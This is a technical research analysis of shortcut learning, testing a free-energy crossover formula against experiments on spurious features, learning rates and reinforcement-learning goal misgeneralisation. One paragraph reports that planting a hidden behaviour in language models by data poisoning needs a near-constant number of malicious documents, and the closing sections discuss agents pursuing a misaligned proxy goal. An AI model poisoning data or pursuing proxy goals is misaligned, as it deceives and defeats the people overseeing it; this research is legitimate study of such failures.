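If the crossover formula is right, we can use it to infer the complexity gap from the number of counterexamples at which accuracy rises. We do this for the ten-class digits, where worst-group accuracy crosses 50% at about 590 counterexamples.

A hedging colour rule gives probability 1 − m/n to the digit that the colour indicates and divides the remaining m/n among the nine others. Its total loss is

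n·H(m/n) + m log 9

With m = 590 and n = 55,000, this comes to about 4,600 nats. If the intended solution has almost no loss and the constants cancel, that total must equal Δλ log n. Since log n is 10.9, Δλ is about 420.

The answer changes considerably with the point one chooses on the curve:

| Accuracy on mismatched images | Counterexamples | Loss of the colour rule (nats) | Implied Δλ |
|---|---|---|---|
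| 27% | 249 | 2,100 | 200 |
| 50% | 590 | 4,600 | 420 |
| 81% | 2,449 | 15,400 | 1,400 |

The estimate of Δλ also depends on how the network handles the counterexamples. If the shortcut has fixed confidence and loses 2 nats on each of the 590 counterexamples, Δλ is 108 instead of 420. If the network memorises them at half a nat each, Δλ is only 27. The five-class curve crosses 50% at about 3,500 counterexamples, which gives a Δλ of about 1,600 under the hedging rule, although that task also involves coloured digits.

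The inference assumes that two separate solutions exist, that 50% accuracy marks the switch between them, and that training ends at the solution with the lower free energy. The small spread between runs is evidence against the first assumption. A gap inferred this way can't test the formula, and neither can the complexity terms inferred from RoBERTa's switch points.

### Count or proportion

An experimenter can separate count from proportion by fixing the number of counterexamples and adding ordinary examples. In the formula by Rolf and colleagues, adding ordinary examples can only help the minority group, because the total size n appears only in a term that falls as n grows. The crossover formula instead predicts that adding them harms the minority group. The harm is slight if the threshold is a count, but grows with the number of ordinary examples if the threshold is a proportion.

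Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this test, though for a different purpose. Their method trains one network to follow the shortcut as closely as possible and a second with extra weight on the images that the first gets wrong. The second network's accuracy therefore indirectly measures how closely the first followed the shortcut. Starting from datasets with 1% counterexamples, they trained the first network on different subsets and the second on all the data.

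| Training data of the first network | Digits | Faces | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| All ordinary images, a fifth of the counterexamples | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| A fifth of the ordinary images, a fifth of the counterexamples | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

If only the number of counterexamples mattered, the last two rows would be equal. If only their proportion mattered, the first and last rows would be equal. In all three datasets, the last row is closer to the first, so proportion explains more of the result than count does.

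On the digits, the subsets with a fifth of the counterexamples contain 98 of them. By the formula for a hedging shortcut, 98 counterexamples can overcome a complexity gap of about 86 with all the ordinary images and 83 with a fifth of the ordinary images. The first network should therefore have followed colour about equally in both cases, but it didn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network also needs enough ordinary images to learn the shortcut. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't account for it because it only compares two finished solutions.

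Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result on CelebA when they fine-tuned a pretrained network on a small balanced set instead of the usual training data. The smallest group in the validation data is 182 blond men, so a balanced set of the four groups has about 730 images. Worst-group accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 46.9% for ordinary training on 1,387 blond men and 161,383 other people. As with subsampling, accuracy was higher with fewer counterexamples because there were far fewer ordinary images. But part of the gain must come from balancing the labels, since half of the people in the balanced set are blond, compared with 15% in the full set.

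Reweighting the training images can also raise worst-group accuracy, without adding or removing any. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), ordinary training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Sampling the suspected minority images more often raised it to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain. These figures come from a single training run.

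In two theoretical analyses of gradient descent, the relevant quantity is also closer to a proportion than a count. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that early in training, the shortcut feature's contribution to the output grows almost linearly with the number of majority examples minus the number of minority examples. With two classes, this difference is 99% of the dataset when 0.5% of examples are counterexamples and 90% when 5% are. Reliance on the shortcut should therefore be almost the same in both cases at first, and the large differences in final accuracy must arise later in training.

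*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, and a third input is a shortcut correlated with the label. If the correlation falls short of perfect by much less than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs in each example, the network follows the third input alone for at least as long as it would take to learn the intended rule without the shortcut. This threshold does not depend on the number of examples.

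At a much larger scale, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant across language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

### A harder intended feature

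The critical count should rise if the intended feature becomes more complex while the shortcut stays the same. Removing pretraining provides the clearest evidence, because it makes birds harder for the network to recognise without changing the data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.9% to 6.9% when they started from random weights. On CelebA it fell only from 46.9% to 39.8%, presumably because 162,770 portraits are enough to learn hair colour from scratch.

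The result is in the predicted direction, but the network without pretraining isn't a clear example of a shortcut solution. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 88%, below the 95% that a perfect background rule would get, so it hadn't fully learned the backgrounds either.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the shortcut. This should reverse the sign of the complexity gap. If backgrounds were much simpler than birds, the network should learn the intended feature with few or no counterexamples.

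| Counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy, naming the bird | Worst-group accuracy, naming the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 36.1% |
| 240 | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| about 2,400 | 91.9% | 93.2% |

The two curves are nearly the same. Birds and backgrounds seem to be about equally complex for this pretrained network, which one would not expect from looking at the pictures. With a complexity gap near zero, the two-solution formula predicts that a handful of counterexamples is enough to break the shortcut, but with 240 the network still misclassifies about a quarter of the worst group. A network that blends two equally easy features would produce this pattern.

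Kirichenko and colleagues varied the intended feature in images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 and served as the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and, depending on the version, showed a 7 or a 9, one of two kinds of clothing, or a car or a truck. When the halves always agreed, networks trained from scratch relied on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0% in all three versions. When 1% or 5% of the images were counterexamples, the networks learned the bottom half well, even for cars and trucks. The threshold for learning the bottom half is therefore below 1% in all three versions, and testing whether it rises with difficulty would require smaller shares of counterexamples.

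Changing the shortcut should have the opposite effect. Sagawa and colleagues simulated data with core and spurious coordinates, and reduced the noise in the spurious ones while keeping 3,000 examples and the same core feature. As the shortcut became more informative, large models did worse on the worst group, while small models barely changed. Reducing this noise changes the shortcut's reliability more than its complexity. *Learning from Failure* (2020) varied the difficulty of a shortcut by adding four levels of noise to the colours of digits, and also varied the share of counterexamples. Testing every noise level with every share would show whether the threshold changes with the shortcut's difficulty.

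### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. For Waterbirds, this set had about 500 images, half of them mismatched. They fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

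| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Five-class digits, 270 counterexamples | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| Five-class digits, no counterexamples | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The last two rows are the most surprising because they show that a network can get every image in its worst group wrong and still contain most of the information needed to get them right. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the mismatched images from Waterbirds before training the earlier layers. Worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and refitting the last layer on balanced training data raised it to 89.9%. Each refit used 56 images per group, so it included only 112 mismatched images.

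Refitting the last layer works only if the earlier layers already contain the feature. In the two-part images with cars and trucks, refitting worked well when at least 1% of the training images were counterexamples, but not when there were none. For networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%. Training every layer from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6%.

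Balance also accounts for part of the gain. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the small balanced Waterbirds set reached 89.3%, not far below the 92.9% from refitting only the last layer. A small number of counterexamples can therefore be enough for the whole network too, as long as it starts with useful features and ordinary images don't outnumber the counterexamples.

Once the features exist, the relevant complexity gap may therefore be the last layer's alone. The fits on 224 training images give a rough upper limit on that gap. Guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats per image, or 155 nats in total, and log 224 is 5.4. If the crossover formula applied to the last layer, a solution that uses the bird could beat guessing only if its λ were below about 29. The layer has more than 2,000 weights, so the solution would have to leave most of them free to vary. Kirichenko and colleagues used a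 penalty that pushes weights to zero, and without it worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

A gap this small makes the results of ordinary training on Waterbirds harder to explain. The 240 mismatched images can overcome a gap of about 112 against a hedging background rule, almost four times the limit for the last layer. By the two-solution formula, a pretrained network should already classify by the bird rather than the background, but it still gets about a quarter of the worst group wrong.

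## Whether trained networks switch at the predicted point

The critical count is the number of counterexamples at which the shortcut and the alternative solution have equal posterior probability around them. Gradient descent only lowers the loss until training ends, without comparing these probabilities. A network can therefore keep the shortcut with far more counterexamples than the critical count, as pretrained networks seem to do on Waterbirds, or give it up with far fewer.

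### Staying too long and leaving too early

In the earlier example of 10,000 images with Δλ = 20 and δ = 2, the critical count is 92. With 300 counterexamples, the intended solution holds practically all of the posterior because its free energy is 416 nats lower than the shortcut's. But suppose every path from the shortcut to the intended solution crosses a ridge where the average loss is 0.05 nats higher than at the shortcut, or 500 nats higher in total over the 10,000 images. Gradient descent wouldn't climb such a ridge unless noise from small batches pushed it over. Even a random walk that samples from the posterior would practically never cross, because weights at the top have e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the probability density of those at the shortcut. More data of the same kind would make the ridge higher in total loss.

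Even without a ridge, a network can stay with the shortcut if the loss slopes down very gently away from it. Once the shortcut gets most examples right, those examples produce small gradients, and the remaining ones may be too few to move the weights quickly. If training stops early, the network keeps a shortcut that more training would have replaced.

A network can also switch below the critical count, because gradient descent minimises only the loss (plus any weight decay), not the complexity term. With 50 counterexamples instead of 300, the intended solution fits the labels better by 100 nats but is 184 nats more complex, so the posterior favours the shortcut. If the loss falls steadily along a path from the shortcut to the intended solution, a long enough run can still reach the intended solution at about half the critical count. It could also follow another downhill path and memorise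 the exceptions.

In that case the shortcut isn't a minimum of the loss, which is also a problem for the formula. Chen and colleagues require the best weights in each region to lie in its interior. If the loss keeps falling as the weights move away from the shortcut, the best weights in any small region around it lie on the edge, and the expansion doesn't apply.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link between training and the posterior, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. It holds that whenever a network in training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size. This could fail mainly if the second solution has both a lower λ and a lower loss, since only the constants could then make the posterior favor the first solution at any size. In their polygon networks, the estimated λ rose at every transition they saw in training. Their analysis supports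 a matching change in the posterior for all of these transitions except possibly two, where it was inconclusive.

The posterior may switch between two regions without a network making the same switch during training, because the regions may be far apart or separated by a ridge. The switch from 5-gon to 6-gon, for example, was never observed in training. For shortcuts, the hypothesis implies that if a network drops the shortcut during training, the posterior would also drop it at some dataset size. It doesn't imply that the network was trained on that many examples.

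### How counterexamples drive learning after the shortcut

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied the gentle slope directly. In one of their tasks, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of ten of them. The shortcut is the product of four others, which usually equals the label. Products of more numbers are much harder to learn by gradient descent, so they could set the difficulty of each rule separately. They trained small two-layer networks on a fresh batch of examples at every step, which rules out memorising.

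The networks learned the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues derive a formula for the size of each rule's gradient at the start of training. We calculate from it that, for lists of 21 numbers, the shortcut's gradient is larger unless counterexamples make up more than about 47% of the data. The number of counterexamples therefore has little influence on which rule the networks learn first, but much more on what happens afterwards.

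Let s be the share of counterexamples. A network that has fully learned the shortcut hedges, giving probability 1 − s to the label that the shortcut points to. With log loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. This is s on an ordinary example and 1 − s on a counterexample. Ordinary examples make up a share 1 − s of the data, so each kind contributes s(1 − s) to the average push towards the intended rule, or 2s(1 − s) in total. An undecided network gives every wrong label a probability of ½, so its total push is ½. Learning the shortcut therefore reduces the gradient for the intended rule to

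4s(1 − s)

of what it would be if the shortcut carried no information, which is the factor that Qiu and colleagues prove.

If learning slows down by the same factor, we can calculate how many examples the network has to see. The table gives this number as a multiple of the number needed when the shortcut is uninformative.

| Share of counterexamples | Gradient for the intended rule | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
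|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 250 | 0.25 |

The last column hardly changes once counterexamples are rare. So gradient descent also has a critical count, but it is the number of times counterexamples appear during training, including repeats. Suppose the intended rule takes a million examples to learn when the shortcut is uninformative. Counterexamples then have to appear about 250,000 times, which takes 12,500 different counterexamples with 20 passes through the data, or 1,250 with 200 passes. This calculation doesn't use the λ of either solution.

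An experimenter may then find either a critical count or a critical percentage, depending on how they set the length of training. If every dataset gets the same number of passes, adding ordinary images doesn't change how often the network sees each counterexample, so the threshold is a count. With a fixed number of steps, adding ordinary images makes the network see each counterexample less often, so the threshold is a percentage. Lee and colleagues trained on coloured digits for a fixed 50,000 steps. If they also did so when training on subsets of the data, this may partly explain why the proportion of counterexamples mattered more than their number.

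The measured slowdown has roughly the shape that the table predicts. Qiu and colleagues measured how long networks took to match the intended rule almost perfectly. This time barely changed as the shortcut's reliability increased to about 80%, then rose steeply. The networks still learned the intended rule perfectly when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the gradient falling earlier in training. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended rule delayed learning of that rule.

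However, repeated examples seem to be less effective than fresh ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs never learned the ten-number product well, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. A network that sees the same counterexamples many times can memorise them, and the gradient disappears. The 1,250 counterexamples in the calculation above are therefore probably too few. A small network could also run out of hidden units to learn the intended rule with. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that units devoted to the shortcut get no gradient towards the intended rule late in training.

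Where the intended rule did emerge, a mostly separate set of hidden units learned it, and the network also kept the shortcut. Using Qiu and colleagues' loss formula for such a network, we calculate that with 5% counterexamples, the network starts to classify them correctly once the intended units alone would give the right label a probability of about 86%. With 1% counterexamples, the figure is about 93%. This change in behaviour needn't happen near the crossover in free energy, because the network moves to a mixture of the two rules, not to the pure intended solution.

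### A linear shortcut against an XOR rule

*Complexity Matters* assumes that the network has already learned the shortcut and analyzes how the gradient changes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows training from the random starting weights. In its task, described earlier, the XOR rule (whether two of the d inputs have the same sign) competes with a shortcut, which is a third input. Here too, each batch consists of new samples.

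At first both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly the square root of d. The third input is useful by itself, so its weight receives a gradient from the beginning. The XOR inputs are useful only in combination, so the gradient for the XOR rule is proportional to how much of the rule the network has already learned. By the second phase, the shortcut is large enough to classify nearly all ordinary examples correctly with high confidence. This suppresses the gradient for the XOR rule, so the rule grows little for the rest of the period the theorem covers.

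That period is the training budget that would be enough to learn XOR without a shortcut, and the theorem needs s to be much smaller than 1/log d. With a batch of 5,000 examples per step, this budget can contain a very large number of counterexamples, so a high count alone doesn't prevent the network from relying on the shortcut. Similarly, in the table above, about 2.6% counterexamples are enough with ten times the budget that the intended rule needs by itself, and about 0.25% are enough with a hundred times. With no extra budget, it takes close to 50%.

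LaBonte and Muthukumar use simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit to study larger shares of counterexamples. The shortcut's weight grows past the value that would give the network the right level of confidence. The counterexamples then reduce the weight, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough counterexamples, several hidden units began to learn XOR after around 500 steps, or 2.5 million examples.

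In the simplified calculation, the shortcut has settled at its hedged confidence and the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2s(1 − s) · log((1 − s)/s)

The XOR rule overtakes the shortcut after a time proportional to 1/R, apart from a logarithm that depends on the rule's starting size. We calculated this time for a starting weight of 0.01. It is 12.6 units with 10% counterexamples, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%, where a unit is one step divided by the learning rate. Multiplying by s, the fraction of counterexamples, gives 1.26, 0.59 and 0.40, which are proportional to the number of counterexamples seen before the switch. So when counterexamples become a hundred times rarer, the number needed for the switch falls by a factor of about three. The count from the hedging version of the Bayesian formula also falls slowly as counterexamples become rarer, for a related reason, since both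 contain the logarithm of the odds that the shortcut is right.

I wouldn't rely on this formula when s is large. A network learns XOR most easily when the shortcut is useless, at 50% counterexamples, but the formula predicts that it never learns XOR there, because R peaks at about 18% and falls to zero at 50%. The formula wrongly assumes that the hidden unit's outgoing weight is always as large as its shortcut weight, so it treats the unit as switched off when there is no shortcut to learn.

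### The learning rate

In that calculation, a network with ten times the learning rate covers the same distance in a tenth of the steps. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that the learning rate affects more than speed. They trained most of their networks until the networks got every training example right, so those with low learning rates had as many steps as they needed. Networks with higher learning rates still relied less on the shortcut, up to the rate at which training became unstable. This held for networks from small fully connected ones to a vision transformer, and for datasets from artificial bit strings to CelebA and Waterbirds.

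They attribute this to the network's confidence, which grows quickly at high learning rates because the weights do. While the network still follows the shortcut, it becomes confidently wrong about the counterexamples, which then account for most of the loss.

Barsbey and colleagues used 2.5% counterexamples for coloured digits. If we simplify that task to two classes, a shortcut that gives 88% probability to its preferred label gets 30% of its total loss from the counterexamples, and one that gives 99.75% gets 98%. The total loss is lowest at 97.5%. Below that, the ordinary examples contribute the larger gradient, so gradient descent strengthens the shortcut. If the network overshoots 97.5%, the counterexamples contribute the larger gradient and gradient descent weakens the shortcut. This correction is strong at 99.75%, where the counterexamples' gradient is about ten times that of the ordinary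 examples. The overshoot in the XOR simulations works in the same way.

Barsbey and colleagues measured how much of a batch's loss came from counterexamples as they trained an 18-layer image network. The highest share reached during training correlated strongly with accuracy on test images where the shortcut was useless. This supports the explanation, but they didn't vary the share independently of the learning rate. Their proposition about confidence shows only that the share grows very quickly, and doesn't establish which solution the network reaches afterwards.

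Each of these artificial datasets had a fixed share of counterexamples, either 2.5% or 10%, so the experiments don't show how far the learning rate moves the threshold. For coloured digits, accuracy ranged from roughly 70% to 90% across learning rates. In the curve Lee and colleagues measured, a gain of that size required more than doubling the number of counterexamples. This comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differed, but a measured threshold reported without its learning rate could easily be off by a factor of two.

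Networks trained with higher learning rates also kept more of their accuracy when Barsbey and colleagues deleted many of the hidden units. This can fit the free energy account, even though a preference for simpler networks seems to favour the shortcut, because these networks had fitted all their training examples. The alternative to the intended solution was therefore the shortcut plus memorised exceptions, which is more complex than the intended solution when there are enough exceptions.

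### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a shortcut is a proxy goal, which usually earns the same reward as the intended goal. The shortcut-breaking examples are the levels where the two goals earn different rewards. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps pursuing a proxy in new situations. Elliott and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues, who described it in 2022, explained it mainly by a bias towards simplicity.

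To extend the free energy formula to this setting, Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. Their version of the posterior gives a policy a weight proportional to exp(−n × average regret), where n is the number of episodes. They prove that Watanabe's expansion still holds for the best policies if, for example, the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The switch between two policies then happens where

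n / log n = Δλ / (difference in regret)

which has the same form as the formula for labelled data. For policies that aren't the best, one has to check an additional condition on the variance.

Their cheese experiment uses an 11 by 11 grid, and α is the share of episodes in which the cheese is in a random place instead of the top left corner. In the run described earlier, α was 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes (a third, according to a figure caption). Abdel Sadek and colleagues had shown in 2025 that when α is 0, so that the cheese is always in the corner, agents learn to go to the corner even if the cheese is later put elsewhere. When α is above zero, the only optimal policies go to the cheese.

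Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 agents with α = 0.6. It averaged 28 while the agents drifted up and left, 126 while they headed for the corner and collected any cheese on the way, and 329 once they went straight to the cheese. Estimates varied a lot between agents, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85 respectively. During the last phase, λ gradually fell although the behaviour stayed the same, so a complexity gap measured just after the switch would be too large.

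The grid is small enough to calculate each policy's regret exactly. With a discount of 0.98 per step, the corner policy's regret is 0.37. Given a complexity gap of 329 − 126 = 203, the posterior would switch from the corner to the cheese at about 4,600 episodes. The corner policy misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, so about 1,900 of the 4,600 would be counterexamples. If the complexity gap stayed the same, the number of counterexamples would be between 1,900 and 2,050 for any α from 0.4 to 0.7.

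These counts depend on treating one unit of reward as one nat. If all rewards were ten times larger, the best policy would be the same, but the posterior would switch much sooner. The agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 training steps. Each step used a batch of episodes, so unless the batches were tiny, the agent had seen far more than 4,600 episodes by then. We can't conclude that it switched late, though, because the conversion between reward and nats is arbitrary.

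The order of the phases is a better test, because it doesn't depend on the exchange rate. By our calculation, the corner policy can hold most of the posterior at some number of episodes only if its λ is below about 110. The estimate is 126, so the posterior should move directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. Yet Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the largest proportion of runs with two transitions. The difference between 110 and 126 is less than two standard errors, so the estimates may be too imprecise. If they are right, gradient descent spent a long time in a policy that never holds most of the posterior.

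The effect of α is in the predicted direction. The limit of 110 rises to 124 at α = 0.4 and falls to 106 at α = 0.7, so agents should be more likely to skip the corner policy when more episodes have the cheese in a random place. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of α and discount. With a discount of 0.99, agents never settled on the corner policy when α was 0.6 or 0.7. With a discount of 0.98, some agents skipped it at α = 0.7. The sweep included no α between 0 and 0.4, so it doesn't show what share of random levels is enough to stop an agent from pursuing the corner.

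The way these agents learn also makes them more likely to keep a proxy goal. Training makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. If the agent goes to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, it gets no reward and the episode changes nothing. In labelled data, counterexamples to a shortcut produce the largest gradients, but here they produce none until the agent finds the cheese by chance.

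The corner policy is not a minimum of the regret, because an agent that moved right slightly more often when the cheese was immediately to its right would get more reward. But the agent almost never moves right, so it rarely encounters that extra reward. Adding levels that separate the goals may therefore do little unless the agent also explores. Other training rules, which compare the reward with an expected value, would at least discourage the actions that led to the empty corner.

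Elliott and colleagues use the result to question the common view that an early policy is a rough version of the later one, which more computation will refine. In their grid, an agent stopped at step 2,000 would be good at reaching the wrong place. Like Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, they also argue that the posterior can give more weight to a simpler, misaligned solution. Their results don't show that this kept the agents at the corner, since a flat region of the regret would have the same effect. Training several agents on different numbers of stored episodes, each until it stopped improving, would help separate the two explanations.
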